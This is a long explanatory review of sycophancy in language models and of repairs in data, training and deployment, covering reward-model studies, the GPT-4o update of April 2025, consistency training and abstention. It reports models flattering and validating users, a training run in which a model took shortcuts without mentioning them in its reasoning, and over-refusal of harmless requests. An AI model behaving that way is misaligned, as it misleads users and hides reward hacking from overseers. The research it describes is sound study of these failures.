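Researchers tested whether reward models could amplify a system's tendency to agree with its users. They added user pressure to factual questions, either by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

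The researchers then had a model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement and fell on prompts where they favoured correction, which is good evidence for the mechanism. However, a model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor, even though the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure may not apply to personal advice, where raters usually can't look up the right answer.

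### Why raters might prefer agreement

A rater may choose a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if the rater knows the user is wrong. The rater may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, since that person is especially likely to believe what the prompt says. Having someone else rate the replies would weaken this effect, but it would not remove a general preference for kind replies.

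Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' working conditions can also affect which replies they prefer. People who spend long shifts reading distressing material might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This preference differs from ordinary sycophancy because a reply can comfort a user without endorsing any belief.

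Suppose raters do 20% of the comparisons under such strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. If they would otherwise choose it half the time, the overall rate rises from 50% to 53%, and the reply's reward rises by about 0.12 units. This increases the odds of the comforting reply by 13% when s is 1 and more than triples them when s is 10.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove this bias, because strain pushes all the affected raters in the same direction. Shared conditions can also reduce the amount of information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

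All these numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis and predict that the more distressing material raters see, the more they prefer replies that offer unconditional validation. Only companies that hold the raters' records could test this directly. Outsiders could test another prediction, that models offer unconditional validation mainly in conversations about distress and not in neutral ones.

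### Eleven models and 2,405 people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often models affirm what users have done or plan to do, and how this affects the users, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They report that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points. People affirmed the user's action on 39% of general advice questions, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. On this reading, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

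These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. The median model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so a rate of 87% corresponds to about a quarter of all the questions. For 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the average rate was 47%. The median model gave a verdict on 1,432 of them, which suggests that models explicitly approved of about a tenth of the statements. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues say that the results also hold when they count implicit affirmation.

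The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed them in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. In one case, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-rated human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

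The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. An individual Reddit user would probably have sided with some of the posters. Testing on these posts also can't show whether a model blames posters too readily, since a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score.

The three experiments compared people who received affirming replies with people who received disapproving ones. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were after affirming replies.

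| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The style of the reply and its supposed source made no significant difference to these judgments. Of the participants who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who received affirming replies. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

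The smallest effect came from the most realistic experiment, where participants knew much more about the conflict than the chatbot did. Even there, a full point on a seven-point scale is a substantial change after one conversation. But the researchers measured intentions rather than later behaviour, and could not know who had been at fault in each participant's past conflict. Some participants may have been right to stand their ground, and a chatbot that always disapproved could have talked them into an unnecessary apology.

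The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they do not show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes later experiments with a neutral AI that presents several perspectives without taking a side.

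In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the comparison with people. Meng writes that top-rated comments and expert advice may not reflect ordinary social life, where people also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

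In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with a separate group of paid online raters. They leave open whether a user's friends would have been more supportive, or more critical because they would have to live with the consequences.

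The criticism weakens the claim that models are more sycophantic than people in general. It affects the experiments much less, because they compared two kinds of reply and did not depend on how often people flatter each other.

### Why users' ratings do not correct it

Users preferred the replies that misled them. Participants rated the quality of affirming replies 9–15% higher than that of disapproving ones, trusted the source more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Participants who saw the source as more objective were more strongly affected by its affirmation.

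A rating can correct a mistake only if the user notices it. Someone whose program crashes knows the code was wrong, but someone told that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may become surer of it. The sister, who suffers much of the harm, does not rate the reply. If the relationship never recovers, the user may not connect this with the advice.

Collecting more ratings would not correct this bias. If users prefer the sycophantic reply 55% of the time, a million ratings give a more precise estimate of that preference than a thousand, but either way the reward model learns to give sycophantic replies about 0.2 extra units of reward.

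The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users initially gave positive ratings even to problematic conversations in which they were becoming dependent on the system or treating it as an authority. The Decoder also cites former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, who said developers had deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

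### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

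A small calculation shows how adding a second signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for agreeing with a false claim by one unit, and users' ratings raise it by two. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the reward falls by 0.4 units overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the reward rises by 0.2 units, and training starts to encourage agreement. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so its explanation is plausible but outsiders can't check it.

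OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it could show that users liked the new model, but not whether they liked it for a bad reason. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

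By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's background instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

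The episode shows that a major developer can release a much more sycophantic model without noticing. It fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues but doesn't test that theory, because several parts of the training changed at once.

### Recent models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are no longer current. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. However, the new model gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Meng's worry about lost empathy therefore has some basis.

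Other tests from 2026 still found a lot of sycophancy. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* gave five assistants diagnostic cases about the mouth and jaw with a misleading hint. Sycophancy rates ranged from 12.5% for Grok with an ordinary hint to 54.0% for Gemini with a hint that seemed to come from an authority. Across the assistants, an authoritative hint made the odds of sycophancy about 2.9 times as high.

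Some extra deference to an authority is reasonable, since a specialist's opinion is better evidence than a stranger's. The assistants erred by letting that opinion outweigh the evidence in the case. In eight of the ten combinations of assistant and hint, they adopted the wrong suggestion more often when their answer without a hint had been wrong than when it had been right. The *Nature* study's method counts only correct answers that become wrong, so it would miss wrong suggestions adopted in cases the assistant had already got wrong.

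Stored memories can also lead to sycophancy, as they did in the PersistBench cases. The researchers chose those cases to test the misuse of memories, so sycophancy is probably much rarer in ordinary conversations. To tell whether a new model has improved, testers also need cases in which the user is right, because a model that disagrees with everyone would never be sycophantic.

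## Repairs in the data and the training

Developers can try to prevent these failures before release by changing the training data or the behavior that training rewards. In recent experiments, such repairs often greatly reduced the problem they targeted, but many made something else worse.

### Filling gaps in the data

The simplest repair is to collect more of whatever data is missing. If speakers of a dialect send 1% of a company's messages, the company needs about a million randomly chosen messages to get 10,000 in that dialect. It could get that many much more cheaply by recruiting speakers, but this only works for gaps it already knows about.

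Developers can also discard less text. The banned-word list that Deas and colleagues studied removed 37 of every 100 documents labelled as African American English, so dropping the list would increase the number of these documents by 59%. That is a modest gain for a dialect so rare in the training text, and dropping the list would also bring back the abusive text it is meant to remove.

When real conversations are scarce or private, developers can make artificial ones. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Shalyminov, 2020) introduced "turn dropout", which alters existing training dialogues so that a system can learn to handle off-topic remarks without real examples of them. Developers can now ask a language model to write whole conversations, but it tends to repeat the most typical ones.

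Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, measured how fully synthetic maths tutoring conversations cover the range of real ones, using features such as how long the student stays confused. Real conversations that they had set aside scored 0.96 out of 1. Conversations written by GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.09, and those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00.

Their remedy separates the plan of a conversation from its wording. A small network learns from 2,500 real sessions to plan a sequence of moves by tutor and student, and a language model then turns each move into a sentence. The planner learns to choose each plan with a probability proportional to its reward. If plans have rewards of 5, 3 and 2, it should use them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning pushes it toward using the highest-reward plan every time. Coverage rose to 0.57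 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.59 with Gemini, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward.

These scores may overstate how well the method works, because many of the features describe the planned moves and the researchers did not test whether the finished text follows the plan. In a more practical test, they trained classifiers on synthetic conversations and tried them on real ones. For judging whether the student's confusion was resolved, a classifier scored 0.79 when trained on real sessions, 0.65 when trained on the new method's conversations, and 0.50 when trained on conversations that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote by itself. For detecting that a session had drifted off topic, a classifier trained on real data scored 0.89. None trained on synthetic data scored above 0.50, and always guessing the most common answer scores 0.48, so the synthetic sessions apparently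 contained almost nothing useful about students who wander off topic.

Asthana and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their conversations, so the effect on replies is unknown. They warn that the method reproduces the biases of the real sessions it learns from, including biases in who appears in them.

### Counting the worst-served group

Even when the data include a small group, training may give it little weight. Let w be a group's share of users and L its average loss, for example its error rate. Ordinary training minimises the average loss,

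w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …,

while worst-group training minimises the largest of L₁, L₂ and so on.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% for 95% of users and 20% for the other 5%. The average is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%, which looks good but hides the high rate in the smaller group. Another model might have error rates of 4% and 8%. Its average is higher, at 4.2%, but its worst-group rate is much lower. Among 10,000 users with one question each, switching to the second model would prevent 60 errors in the small group and cause 190 more in the large one. People who care more about equal treatment than about the total number of errors may still prefer the second model.

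To improve a model's performance on the group with the highest error rate, a developer can start with equal weights for all groups and, after each training round, multiply each group's weight by e^(η·L), where L is the group's error rate and η controls how fast the weights change. If η is 5 and the error rates are 2% for a large group and 20% for a small one, the weights after the first round are in the ratio e^0.1 to e^1, so the small group gets 71% of the weight in the next round.

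If some users' requests are so ambiguous that no model could get below a 15% error rate, this method keeps giving their group more weight, which makes answers worse for other users without helping the ambiguous group. Large models can also memorise a small group's training examples. The training loss is then near zero for every group, so changing the weights does almost nothing, even if new users from the small group still get many wrong answers. The method also requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to. A group with an 8% error rate may contain a smaller, unlabelled group with a 30% error rate.

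Changing the mix of training data, as developers do when they select training speech by dialect, has a similar effect to changing the weights. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) did this for chatbots by increasing the share of conversations with several turns, a neglected kind of data. They had GPT-4.1 compare a model's reply to a request late in a conversation with the same model's reply to that request on its own. For an early version of Olmo 3 7B, GPT-4.1 preferred the reply from the conversation only 30.1% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

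Fine-tuning on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this figure to 42.9%, but accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.7% to 61.4%, and the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 81.3 to 76.7. When the researchers instead added 10,000 conversations to a later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the judge's preference rose from 35.0% to 41.2%. MMLU accuracy barely changed, and the instruction score fell by about one point. Graf and colleagues suggest that a model that copies replies also picks up the weaknesses of whatever wrote them, while learning from pairs depends less on how good the replies are.

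### Training on whole conversations

Every request in those tests made sense on its own, but models do much worse when each message gives only part of a task, as in the snowball problem that Laban and colleagues used. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) recovered much of the lost performance by using the same model as both teacher and student.

The model first trains on examples in which the assistant waits, or asks for a specific missing fact, until it has everything it needs. In the second stage, the teacher gets all the facts as a list in one message, while the student gets them one at a time, with its own earlier replies in between. Training then adjusts the student to match the teacher's next-word probabilities at each point in the final answer. In the snowball problem, the teacher would give "five" a high probability, and the student would learn to do the same even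 after an early guess of three.

Llama 3.1 8B's score on split maths problems rose from 44.7 to 71.7, close to the 71.5 it originally scored with the facts in one list. The first stage alone raised it only to 55.6. Phi-4, the largest of the five models, improved from 61.2 to 82.4 but stayed below its list score of 89.4. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, also improved on split problems, but its score on complete lists fell from 60.2 to 52.6. Chen and colleagues think the model has too little spare capacity for the new behaviour.

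The maths-trained models also learned other tasks quickly. With at most 67 extra examples, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 45.0 to 84.9 on split software commands. Two of the models ended up above their original scores for complete lists, so some of the improvement on this task came from learning the required format. The test set had only about 100 maths problems, and the simulated users were cooperative. In a small extra test where users stated false values and corrected them later, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before.

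Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained a model with reinforcement learning on whole conversations. The model earned one point for a correct final answer, or for abstaining when the conversation stopped before it had all the facts. The curriculum began with complete problems, moved on to problems in two pieces, and added another piece whenever the average reward reached 80% of its initial level, up to five pieces. Without this gradual increase, long conversations at first produce so few correct answers that the model has little to learn from.

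When instructions came in pieces, Qwen3-8B kept an average of 62.6% of its single-message score across four tasks before training and 75.1% after. Training also raised its rate of abstaining when facts were missing from 33.5% to 73.4%. Its scores on complete instructions changed by at most 3.2 points. Training it to imitate conversations by the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro helped much less, raising abstention to 49.0% and leaving the share of the single-message score at 62.7%.

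Too much training in abstaining badly degrades the model. The table shows how the smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed as the researchers increased the share of training conversations with missing facts.

| Training conversations with missing facts | Share of single-message score kept | Abstained when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
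| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

To see why, let m be the share of conversations with missing facts, and let a be the model's chance of solving a complete problem. If the model can't tell whether a fact is missing, abstaining scores m points on average and answering scores (1 − m)·a. With m at 10%, abstaining scores higher only when a is below 11%. With m at 50%, it scores higher on every problem that the model is not certain to solve. Real models can partly tell when something is missing, but a model that does this poorly will learn to abstain on nearly every problem.

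### Rewarding the same answer

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer when only something irrelevant in the input changes. Wagner and colleagues write this requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g is a change such as a paraphrase or an added opinion. Developers don't need to know the right answer, because the model's own reply to the original question x serves as the target for the altered question g(x).

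In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models gave to multiple-choice questions, then trained each model to give the same answers when the user said they preferred a wrong option. On new questions, Gemini resisted wrong suggestions 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, while its accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Gemma 3 27B's resistance rose more, from 67.8% to 79.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

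The source of the target answers made a large difference. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell to 66.4%. Like Asthana's synthetic tutoring sessions, answers taken from another model carry over that model's limits.

In a separate run, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to refuse disguised versions of harmful requests that it refused when they were stated plainly. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also began to refuse many harmless requests that look harmful, a problem known as over-refusal. In one test of such requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

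Over-refusal can affect far more people than the attacks do. A service might get a million requests a day, of which 1% are harmless but look harmful and 0.01% are attacks. At the rates above, the training would stop about 65 attacks a day and cause about 2,500 unnecessary refusals. A developer might accept this if the attacks could kill people, but not if they produced rude poems. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alikes to the training data would fix the problem. Some of their milder settings also caused fewer refusals but gave weaker protection.

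A model that ignores users' suggestions also ignores the correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied four forms of consistency training to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that the models got wrong without help and added either a correct hint or a wrong one, such as "I believe the answer is B". Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions. All four methods made the models follow hints much less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

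This loss matters because users often have knowledge that the model lacks. Irpan and colleagues could not detect the loss in their earlier tests because every hint in those tests was wrong.

The training also worked best for hints placed as they were in training, where every hint came before the question. For hints of similar strength, one method cut Llama's following of wrong hints by 82% when they came before the answer options, but by only 17% when they came after. Part of another method's apparent success with Gemma came from a bias toward answer D. After that training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that contained no hint. A model that chooses D so often seldom follows hints toward A, B or C, even if it has not learned to judge them.

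Training reduced the influence of hints, but the mechanism inside the models that carries hints to the answer still worked. Gupta and colleagues located a few components of this mechanism and reset them to the state they had without the hint. This corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions increased the influence of hints again, but the same thing happened in models that had not received the earlier training, so this relapse may not be specific to the repair.

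Gupta and colleagues also tried to teach Gemma and Llama which hints to follow, by choosing training answers according to whether the hint was right. The models then kept more of their reliance on correct hints, but mostly because the whole repair became weaker. Their paper cites a more promising experiment by another team, in which half the hints were right and only correct answers earned a reward. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

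Consistency training can also spread a fault that a model already has, because it uses the model's own behaviour as the target. Africa and Mani (cited by Wagner et al. and Gupta et al.) found that such training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Irpan et al. avoided a similar problem in their safety run by keeping only the cases where the model had refused the plain request.

### Teaching the reasons behind rules

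If moving a hint to a new place can undo much of a repair, training on examples alone may prepare a model poorly for situations nobody foresaw. Some developers hope to do better by teaching models why a rule exists.

An assistant might have a rule to give the number of a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide. A model that has learned only the rule may interrupt a novelist who is checking a scene, and may miss a user who never uses the word but is giving away everything he owns. A model that has learned the rule's purpose, which is to protect someone in danger, could handle both. Many behaviours fit the training examples equally well, and teaching the purpose is supposed to help the model learn the one the developers meant.

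OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of its detailed style guidance. The company argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring training methods that would teach models why the principles matter.

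That is a statement of aims, and a better-organised document is no evidence that models behave better. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same cases, give explanations to only one, and compare the copies on kinds of cases neither had seen. The most useful cases would be those, like the novelist's, in which the rule and its purpose call for different responses. The test would also have to score the models' behaviour, since a model can learn to recite a reason without acting on it.

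There is some indirect evidence that a model can learn a general habit from narrow training. Chen and colleagues taught models to wait for missing facts in maths problems, and those models then needed few extra examples to do well on other tasks. But waiting for a missing number is much simpler than weighing honesty against harm.

Relying on judgment also makes a model harder to check. Anyone can see whether a reply contains a crisis line number, but readers may disagree about whether it shows enough care. When a rule is simple and mistakes are serious, a developer may reasonably keep the rule and also teach the model the reason for it.

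### Penalties that hide the problem

Some repairs hide a problem without fixing it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting credit without doing a task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

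An example with invented numbers shows how such a penalty can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time and a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time. The model earns one point for success and loses half a point if it mentions a shortcut in its reasoning. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.6 points, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.4, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 0.9. The penalty makes open shortcuts score worse than honest attempts, but training still favours shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

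The result is worse than a repair that simply fails, because developers read a model's reasoning partly to find out when it takes shortcuts. After such training, they find fewer shortcuts and may conclude that the problem is going away. Dragan and Popa give this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed for agreeing with false claims carries a similar risk. A developer can guard against this by keeping a separate check that isn't used in training. To catch shortcuts in programming, for example, the developer could run the finished program on new inputs. Code written only to pass the known tests will probably fail on them, whether or not the model mentioned the shortcut.

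## Repairs while the system runs

Many companies build assistants on a language model that they cannot retrain. They can still control when the assistant asks questions or declines to answer, what text the model receives, and who or what checks the replies.

### Asking before acting

Models often answer when the user has given only part of a task. A clarifying question can fill the gap, but it takes the user's time, and some answers would not change the response. Under decision theory, the assistant should ask when the value of the information outweighs the time the question takes. That value is the expected result of acting after hearing the user's answer, minus the expected result of acting now.

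Suppose a user in Britain tells an assistant to buy a train ticket to Newport. The user has an 80% chance of meaning the city in Wales and a 20% chance of meaning the village in Essex. The right ticket is worth 10 points, the wrong one loses 20, and asking a question loses 1. Buying the Welsh ticket at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points on average. After asking, the assistant always buys the right ticket, which is worth 10. The value of information is therefore 6 points, more than the 1 point lost by asking, so the assistant should ask.

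If the user only wants a timetable, a wrong guess might deduct 2 points, because the user has to correct it. Showing the Welsh timetable at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8, or 9.6 points. Asking first would gain only 0.4 points and lose 1, so the assistant should show the timetable and let the user correct it if it's wrong.

If an assistant is 80% confident in two cases that call for different decisions, no confidence threshold gets both right. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Value of Information*. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, predict the possible answers to a question, and re-estimate the probabilities given each answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative.

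Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tried a similar method on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. In another test on ambiguous factual questions, the method asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, as in the timetable example, while the other methods asked more often. Extra reasoning did not substitute for the method, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings.

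Those users were simulated. The best evidence from real people comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026). Although the researchers retrained a model, Qwen3-8B, their results show how much the choice of question matters. The model had to find out what was missing from a request for a picture. In simulations where both models asked the same number of questions, the retrained model's final description contained 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% for the original model's. Then, in 456 sessions, 76 people tried to reproduce pictures they had seen. With the retrained model, the results were closer to the target, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time.

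The trained models had more trouble deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could end the questioning themselves, they stopped too early and recovered 7–13 percentage points fewer details in simulation.

Clarifying questions help when a request is incomplete or the model would otherwise answer too soon. They do little when the user has a false belief and the model makes the same mistake, because nothing prompts either of them to question it.

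### Declining to answer

When the model lacks an obscure fact, users can't supply it, so the useful repair is for the system to abstain. The two basic measures of abstention are coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Any system can look accurate by answering only the easiest questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their risk at equal coverage.

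In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on trivia questions with Qwen3-14B. Their scoring rule, like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed, made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold.

To estimate that chance, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the result on 500 other questions. They also trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers and left the answering model unchanged. The table gives their results, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, as approximate counts per 1,000 questions.

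| Basis for answering | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 202 | 156 | 46 |
| The separate checker | 309 | 264 | 45 |

The checker let through over a hundred more right answers without adding wrong ones. But on questions from a second collection, it scored lower than a system that never answers, though higher than relying on the model's own confidence.

A developer can also set the threshold from a target error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that measures the error rate among accepted answers on a calibration set, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. If 80 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, the true rate is below about 9.6% with 95% confidence, which meets a target of 10%. If 8 of 100 are wrong, the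 upper limit is about 14%, so the developer needs a stricter threshold or more data.

This guarantee fails under distribution shift, because calibration is an average over one mix of questions. Suppose a system gives the same confidence, 80%, to common history questions and to obscure ones. It gets 95% of the common ones right and 65% of the obscure ones, and the calibration set has equal numbers of each, so 80% is correct on average. If 90% of the questions users ask are obscure, only 68% of the answers are right, but the reported confidence is still 80%. The system is most likely to confuse the two kinds where it had little training data, which is also where abstaining matters most. Terven and colleagues cite earlier work in which a checker improved after its developers included examples from outside its main source. Including such examples helps with shifts the developers can foresee.

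High confidence can be misleading even without an obvious shift. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two small models gave some answers at least 95% confidence, but only about 74% of those answers were right. Rejecting the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy by 3.1 points for one model and 5.5 for the other. Calibration could lower the stated confidence for the whole group to 74%, but it could not identify which answers were wrong.

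Asking a model to check its own answers helps more on some subjects than others. According to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking let Qwen-7B answer 46% of science exam questions at a 10% error rate, compared with 1% of questions at the same error rate when it used the average probability of the words in each answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the gain was modest, and two other models did worse with self-checking. Misconceptions are hard to catch this way because a model that has learned one may repeat the error when it checks its answer. For the same reason, abstention removes mistakes the model is uncertain about but leaves most of its confident biases in place.

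### Rewriting what the model reads

A model can answer wrongly even when the conversation contains all the necessary facts, as the experiments with split instructions showed. One repair separates working out what the user wants from doing it. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Liu and colleagues that reconstructs a single complete instruction from the conversation before a model carries it out. In the snowball problem, the first step would write out Jay's target, his rate of work and the melting as one question. The second step would answer that question without seeing the earlier wrong guess of three hours. But if the first step leaves out the melting, the second step cannot detect the omission.

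Starting a new conversation also removes earlier wrong guesses, along with everything else. Setti and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the user is still adding requirements. Summarising the conversation is a compromise, and is often necessary in long conversations because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The losses add up when a system summarises its own summaries. A detail with a 95% chance of surviving each round has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the user's messages word for word and summarising only the model's replies, although those sometimes contain work worth keeping, such as a draft program.

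Setti and colleagues keep the whole conversation and label its parts. Their program scores each user message for relevance to the goal, using similarity of meaning, shared words, and a bonus for messages in the middle of the conversation, which models tend to neglect. It then gives the model all the messages, each with its score and a label of "confirmed" or "uncertain". Average scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%, and results became more consistent in seven of the nine.

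It is doubtful that the labels caused the improvement. One of the maths problems asks what percentage of 20 dance students take hip-hop. The user says that 20% chose contemporary, 25% of the remainder chose jazz, and the rest are in hip-hop. The answer is 60%, whatever the class size. Yet the program marked the class size as confirmed, and both the question and the final fact about "the rest" as uncertain. The method also restates all the messages together at the end, so comparing it with the unlabelled conversation can't separate the effect of the labels from that of restating.

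The method also needs a description of the goal, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer", and it runs on the last turn. An open-ended conversation has no fixed goal, and nobody knows which turn will be the last.

### Looking things up

In retrieval, a search program finds documents and adds them to the model's input. This is the most direct repair for facts that are missing from the training data or have changed since training, but it adds a step that a conversation can disrupt.

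Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models with seven retrieval methods in 1.5 million simulated conversations. Answering each of their 750 questions required several linked facts. One question was who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* (the answer is Barbra Streisand). In the conversational version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the man starred in something, and only then names the show. The second message alone contains almost nothing to search for.

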